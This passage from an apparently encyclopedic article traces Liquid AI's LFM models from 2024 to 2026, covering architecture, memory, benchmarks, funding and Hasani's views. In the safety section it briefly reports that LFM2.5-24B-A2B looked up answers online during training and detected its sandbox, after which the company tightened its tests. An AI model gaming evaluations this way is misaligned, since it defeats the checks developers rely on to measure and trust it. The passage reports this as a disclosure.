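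The smallest model had the best results for its size, coming first among ten models on every test except HellaSwag, where five rivals beat it. LFM-3B was close to Microsoft's slightly larger Phi-3.5 on three tests and well behind it in mathematics. By Liquid AI's own figures, LFM-3B beat Phi-3.5 on one of the five tests, by a tenth of a point, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on two. VentureBeat's *MIT spinoff Liquid debuts non-transformer AI models and they're already state of* nevertheless reported that the LFMs outperformed both. LFM-40B did best on MMLU-Pro, where it scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it came seventh of eight on HellaSwag.

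These scores were competitive for small models in 2024, but they don't show how much the new architecture contributed, because Liquid AI also credited its training data and methods. It published no comparison with a transformer of the same size trained on the same data in the same way, which would have been needed to isolate the architecture's effect. The company acknowledged several weaknesses, including writing code without examples, precise calculation and counting the r's in "strawberry". It has since marked the whole generation of models as deprecated.

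### Memory and long texts

The company's main technical claim concerned memory. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every attention layer, so the memory it needs grows with the text. A model with 28 such layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number, would need about 115 kilobytes per token, or 3.7 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. That is a lot of extra memory on a phone or laptop, where the weights of a model with 3.1 billion parameters already take up 6.2 gigabytes at the same precision.

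A recurrent network's state stays the same size however long the text becomes, so its memory use does not grow. Liquid AI reported that the LFMs needed nearly constant memory as inputs grew, and that LFM-3B used less memory than Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

A model with a fixed amount of memory must compress what it has read and may lose something it needs later. Long-term memory had been a weak point of LTCs. The company tested LFM-3B on RULER, which measures how well a model uses long inputs. Its score fell only from 94.4 at about 4,000 tokens to 89.5 at 32,000, where Phi-3.5 scored 87.3 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 74.1. If these figures are right, the LFMs had largely overcome the LTC's weakness up to 32,000 tokens. They could not handle longer inputs, while Phi-3.5 and the newer Llama models accepted up to 128,000 tokens, though with falling accuracy.

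### A mostly secret architecture

Liquid AI published no equations, layer counts or technical paper with the release. It described the building blocks as "adaptive linear operators whose actions are determined by inputs". An ordinary linear layer computes

y = Wx

where x is the input and training fixes the matrix W. An adaptive one computes

y = W(x)x

so that the matrix itself depends on the input. A fixed operator might double every signal it receives, while an adaptive one might double a signal in one sentence and nearly silence it in another.

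This resembles the central idea of the LTC and, even more closely, that of Liquid-S4. But the description also fits attention, which computes its weights from the input too, and the company acknowledged that its framework covered many existing designs. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the description whether the LFMs contained any attention, although their nearly constant memory use implies that they used little of the ordinary kind. Liquid AI did not mention the worm in the announcement and explained the word "Liquid" as a homage to its roots in adaptive systems.

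The company offered less on explainability than it had at the launch. It wrote that it could analyse the models with signal-processing methods and examine their internals, but it gave no example of a decision explained this way. According to MIT News's summary, a Wired article said only that the new model had "the potential" to be more transparent than conventional ones.

Liquid AI also kept the weights private, so people could use the models only through hosted services. The company described its approach as open science but said it wanted to preserve its competitive edge. Withholding the weights was awkward for models meant to run on customers' own devices, and it kept researchers from examining the architecture or measuring memory use themselves. Many early users found the answers very fast, but several found that LFM-40B failed simple logic puzzles.

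Later outside scores for LFM-40B were lower than the company's tables might suggest. Artificial Analysis' *LFM 40B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives it 9 on an index where comparable models average 10, though the score is an estimate and the index includes tests newer than the model. Opper's *LFM 40B* lists 43% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the company's 55.63%. Opper, which sells access to AI models, doesn't say who ran the test, and different prompts can change such scores. Still, a gap of more than twelve points on the model's best benchmark is a reason to treat the company's result with caution.

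### AMD and the Series A

On 13 December 2024, Liquid AI announced a Series A, its first large round after the seed stage. Kant (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Liquid AI closes $250 million early-stage funding round led by AMD*, that the chipmaker AMD led the $250 million investment. Bloomberg put the valuation at about $2.3 billion, seven to eight times what it was a year earlier. OSS Capital, PagsGroup and Duke Capital Partners invested again, and Lechner also names Shopify, Samsung and the Emirati technology group G42 among the backers.

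Hasani told Bloomberg that the company had spent the year proving that an alternative to transformers could be scaled up, according to TelecomTalk's *Liquid AI Raises USD 250 Million to Build Worm-Inspired AI Models*. The company had trained LFMs of up to 40 billion parameters with useful results, which supported his claim about scale. Investors might have seen in private how far the models' design departed from a transformer, but the public could not verify it.

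Besides a stake in the company, AMD gained a partner that would adapt its models to AMD's hardware. The agreement covered graphics processors, which do most of the computing in AI data centres, central processors, and neural processing units, which run neural networks on laptops and other devices at low power. AMD competes with NVIDIA, whose chips dominate AI computing, and customers have more reason to buy AMD's processors if models run well on them. Small models that need little memory are especially useful for selling laptops that can run AI without connecting to a data centre. The agreement was probably not exclusive, since Liquid AI had said in September that it was also optimising the LFMs for chips from NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Cerebras and Apple.

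Mathew Hein, AMD's chief strategy officer for corporate development, explained the investment by saying that AMD believed there was still "a lot of innovation continuing in AI". Liquid AI planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and on models for particular industries, including consumer electronics, biotechnology, telecommunications and finance. The company had shown its first products at an MIT event in October, but McKay noted in *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture* that it had not yet named any clients.

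## Leading Liquid AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, people could use Liquid AI's models only through hosted services. The next year, under Hasani, the company turned to small models that anyone can download and run on a phone, laptop or robot. It released the first, LFM2, with open weights on 10 July 2025. In the press release, Hasani said the company had optimised LFM2 "for on-device deployment on any processor". Five days later, the company launched LEAP, a platform for building AI into local hardware without the cloud, and Apollo, an iPhone app for trying the models (Liquid AI, 2025).

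The company also published the architecture, which it had mostly kept secret in 2024. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists all four founders among its contributors. It describes five language models, from 350 million parameters to a mixture of experts with 8.3 billion. The company trained them partly to imitate the word predictions of an internal model from the first generation, LFM1.

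### An automated search for the architecture

On The Cognitive Revolution's July 2026 podcast *Intelligence on the Edge*, Hasani said that a few influential researchers at each AI lab choose the architecture from personal experience, and called this practice broken. Liquid AI had the same problem. Its early staff included Jimmy Smith, an inventor of the state-space model S5, and Michael Poli and Stefano Massaroli, who had worked on a convolutional design called Hyena. The founders had developed liquid networks. Hasani said the company automated its choice of architecture to remove "even our own biases".

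The search combined different kinds of layers into candidate models and ran them on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop with an AMD Ryzen processor. The company discarded candidates that were too slow or used too much memory. It judged quality by training the candidates and scoring them on more than 50 internal tests, then kept those with the best trade-offs between quality, speed and memory. An earlier prototype, STAR, had relied on indirect measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but these did not reliably predict performance on real tasks or devices.

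The search included CfCs and Liquid-S4, along with Mamba and several forms of linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation. It repeatedly selected a simpler mixture of gated short convolutions and a few attention layers. Adding state-space or linear-attention layers did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or made them use more memory.

### How the layers work

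A gated short convolution combines each token with the two before it. For one of the many numbers that represent a token, the main calculation is

zₜ = Cₜ(w₀Bₜhₜ + w₁Bₜ₋₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂Bₜ₋₂hₜ₋₂)

Here h is the incoming value at each token, and the weights w stay fixed after training. The layer computes the gates B and C from the tokens. B controls how much each token contributes, and C controls how much of the result passes on. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and every h and gate equals 1, the result is 1. If B for the previous token then drops to 0, the result falls to 0.7, and if C drops to 0, nothing passes on.

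A layer that covers three tokens takes little computation, but it cannot retrieve a name from several pages earlier. LFM2's attention layers do that. They use grouped-query attention, in which several parallel comparisons share one stored set of keys and values.

LFM2-1.2B has ten convolutional layers and six attention layers. Each attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number the six layers need about 12 kilobytes per token, or 400 megabytes for the longest text the model accepts (32,768 tokens). If all sixteen layers were attention layers, they would need almost 1.1 gigabytes. The convolutional layers only have to keep the last two tokens, which takes about 80 kilobytes in total, however long the text is.

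Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* called the models the fastest on-device foundation models on the market and twice as fast as Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The company's later measurements support the comparison with Qwen3 better than the claim to be fastest on the market. On a Galaxy S25 phone, LFM2-1.2B processed a prompt of about 1,000 tokens at 335 tokens per second, compared with 140 for Qwen3-1.7B, 229 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 377 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On the laptop, Gemma was faster than LFM2-1.2B at both processing prompts and generating text.

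### LFM2.5 and LFM3

The next generation, LFM2.5, kept the architecture but changed the training. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5*, published in January 2026, the company raised the pretraining of its 1.2-billion-parameter model from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens and used much more reinforcement learning. It also released a version that reasons in writing before it answers. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reported that this version matched the larger Qwen3-1.7B on a combined index of ten benchmarks, though it trailed on MMLU-Pro and a mathematics competition.

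By August, the company was aiming LFM2.5 at local agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* reports that the model runs on a phone at 30 tokens per second, faster than most people read.

LFM3 followed on 27 October 2026 with a new architecture. For Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the company expanded its search to 14 combinations of device and software, including a Raspberry Pi, graphics processors and a Qualcomm neural processing unit. The text model, LFM3-1.7B, has 24 layers:

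- 13 gated short convolutions, which now cover seven tokens instead of three
- 5 layers of sliding-window attention, which compare a token with only the most recent 256
- 6 layers of full attention, which can reach any earlier token.

At the 10,000th token of a text, the convolutional layers use 91 positions between them, the sliding-window layers use 1,280 and the full-attention layers use 60,000. The total is 61,371, compared with 240,000 if all 24 layers used full attention. The sliding-window layers also need to store keys and values for only 256 tokens. Almost all the remaining work comes from the six full-attention layers, and it still grows with the length of the text.

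LFM3-1.7B averaged 49.4 on the company's tests, ahead of LFM2.5-2.6B (31.6) and Qwen3.5-9B (47.2), a model more than five times its size. Almost half the tests involve agents or tools, which the company had specifically trained LFM3-1.7B for. Qwen3.5-9B was well ahead on graduate-level science questions (80.4 against 63.4) and on a test with texts of about 128,000 tokens (87 against about 66), even though LFM3-1.7B accepts texts twice that long.

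### A comparison with Qwen

Two weeks before LFM3, the company released its largest LFM2.5 model, a mixture of experts with 24 billion parameters that uses 2 billion at a time. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. At four bits per parameter, the Liquid AI model's weights would take up about 12 gigabytes and the Qwen model's about 17.5. The scores are the company's own, and higher is better in every row.

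| Subject | Benchmark | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and tools | AutomationBench | 27.69 | 8.72 |
| | BFCLv4 | 65.01 | 65.00 |
| | ToolSandbox | 80.71 | 75.02 |
| | LiveClaw | 48.09 | 38.19 |
| | PinchBench | 83.18 | 89.93 |
| | τ³-Bench Banking | 8.04 | 7.63 |
| | WebArena Verified | 26.75 | 37.62 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 96.75 | 93.06 |
| | IFBench | 74.69 | 64.21 |
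| | Multi-IF | 84.38 | 81.53 |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | 74.42 | 83.69 |
| | AA-Omniscience | −24.90 | −24.35 |
| | HLE | 7.40 | 7.69 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 96.04 | 96.73 |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Verified | 51.00 | 66.20 |
| | SciCode | 32.71 | 37.35 |

Each model leads on eight benchmarks. Five of the differences are smaller than one point, including Liquid AI's lead of 0.01 on BFCLv4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Without those five, Liquid AI's model leads on six benchmarks and the other model on five.

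The Liquid AI model follows instructions more closely than Qwen's and scored three times as high on AutomationBench, which tests work in business applications. Qwen's model is much better at fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified), using websites (WebArena Verified) and answering advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond). Liquid AI's smaller model is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a fast laptop assistant for routine office tasks, while a programmer would probably do better with Qwen's. Liquid AI recommends pairing its model with web search for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

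### Whether the models descend from liquid networks

Hasani and his company present LFMs as a continuation of the earlier research. He told McKinsey that LFMs built on everything the founders had learned from nature, physics and algorithms in a decade of work. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, LTCs inspired the way LFM2 adapts to nearby and distant context. Razzaq and colleagues include LFM2 in their history of liquid networks and write that it scaled "liquid-inspired architectures" to billions of parameters.

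However, LFM2's published layers contain no LTC differential equation, no time constant and no neuron whose state decays. In an LTC, the input changes how quickly the past fades. The gates in LFM2's convolution change how strongly a token counts, but its direct influence always ends after two more tokens. Razzaq and colleagues exclude from their survey any model that has neither a continuous-time formulation nor a mechanism that corresponds to one. Applied strictly, that rule would seem to exclude LFM2.

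On the podcast, Hasani said that the original networks did not scale because their nonlinear steps are hard to run in parallel. He estimated that even the closed-form version could perhaps reach only 1 to 10 million neurons.

He considers the gate the part that survived. He described input-dependent gating as "a liquid structure" and pointed out that Liquid-S4 had brought input dependence to state-space models before Mamba did. He is right about Liquid-S4, but input-dependent gates long predate liquid networks. Razzaq and colleagues note that the LSTM's forget gate acts like an adjustable time constant, which makes the LSTM mathematically closer to an LTC than LFM2's convolution is. The technical report relates the gated short convolution to parts of Hyena, Mamba and similar models.

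The link to liquid networks is therefore mainly through people and ideas. The founders' work on small networks and changing inputs probably shaped what they looked for, but their own search selected a different design even though CfC and Liquid-S4 were among the options.

### Interpretability and safety tests

The early claims about interpretability rested on the 19-neuron driving controller, and the proofs about LTCs' stability and causality depend on the LTC equation. None of this evidence applies to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and different equations. Researchers can study the open weights, which they could not do with the 2024 models, but the same is true of any open transformer.

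The technical report describes LTCs as "maintaining interpretability" and evaluates LFM2 on quality, speed and memory use. Hasani told McKinsey that LFMs give businesses more "control, certainty, and reliability" because the company designs them systematically. A systematic search can show that a model is fast enough for a phone, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

Liquid AI reported that its speech model, LFM2-Audio, scored 98.85 out of 100 on one test of refusing adversarial requests, compared with 88.46 for a larger Qwen model and 44.23 for Moshi, another speech model. The company removed examples containing refusals from the fine-tuning data for its text models, so the speech model's score is not a reliable guide to how they would do.

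Another test measures whether a model declines factual questions that it can't answer correctly. Judging by its scores, LFM3-1.7B answered about 7% of the questions correctly and about 7% wrongly, and declined the rest. Qwen3.5-9B answered 13% correctly but about 41% wrongly. Declining is better for a small model that can look things up.

The company has also disclosed problems with its models. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how small reasoning models can repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit, and presents a training method that cut the rate of such loops by up to 90%. While training LFM2.5-24B-A2B, the company found that the model looked up answers online instead of working them out, and that it detected it was running in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The company tightened its sandboxes and used sealed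 ones for the published scores. These disclosures describe the models' behaviour but do not explain their internal workings.

### Decision models, Liquid Context and partners

The first LFM3 release has six models, all trained from the same base. Four handle text, images, audio or a combination of these. The other two, the d1 decision models, are specialised versions of the vision model and the combined model.

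In September 2026, Liquid AI announced Liquid Context for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. The software learns a user's routines and preferences from signals on the device and passes relevant details to AI agents the user has chosen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon* that the full profile stays on the device and that agents receive only what the user allows. But some of those agents can run in the cloud, so the privacy of the details they receive depends on who operates them.

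The chipmakers AMD, Qualcomm and Ambarella endorsed LFM3 at its launch. AMD had led Liquid AI's Series A, so its praise is not independent. Anthony (2026), in *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context*, also reports a collaboration with Mercedes-Benz to put AI in its cars. Hasani said on the podcast that a 600-megabyte model would provide the car's voice, and that Shopify was already using Liquid AI's models to improve search and recommendations.

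### Hasani's public statements

In these years Hasani mainly argued that much of AI should run outside data centres. When announcing a set of small task-specific models in September 2025, he told SiliconANGLE (2025) that "we ship intelligence to the device" instead of sending every token to a data centre, and listed speed, privacy, resilience and cost as the benefits. On the podcast he also said that there was not enough energy to run all AI centrally, and that nobody needs the most advanced model to extract data from a document.

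Hasani does not think small models can replace large ones. He told McKinsey that he believed in a "hybrid future", with large data centres working on scientific discovery and devices handling everyday problems. When the podcast's host asked about running a personal assistant on a laptop, he said that no local model, including Liquid AI's, was good enough without further training, which he expected to cost between tens of dollars and a few thousand. To protect privacy, he suggested using a small model to remove personal details before anything goes to the cloud.

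In the McKinsey interview, he discussed safety mainly in terms of dependability. He argued that a car cannot rely on the cloud for a critical safety feature because the connection may fail. He called himself a techno-optimist both there and on the podcast, where he urged people to respond to AI with curiosity instead of fear.

Hasani also said on the podcast that liquid networks do not keep learning after training, correcting a common misunderstanding. His speaker page at MIT Technology Review describes them as able to "stay adaptable even after training", which is easy to misread. SXSW London has listed him as a speaker, and AI Infra Summit's *Interview With Ramin Hasani, Co-founder & CEO, Liquid AI* introduced him as a main-stage speaker for 2026.
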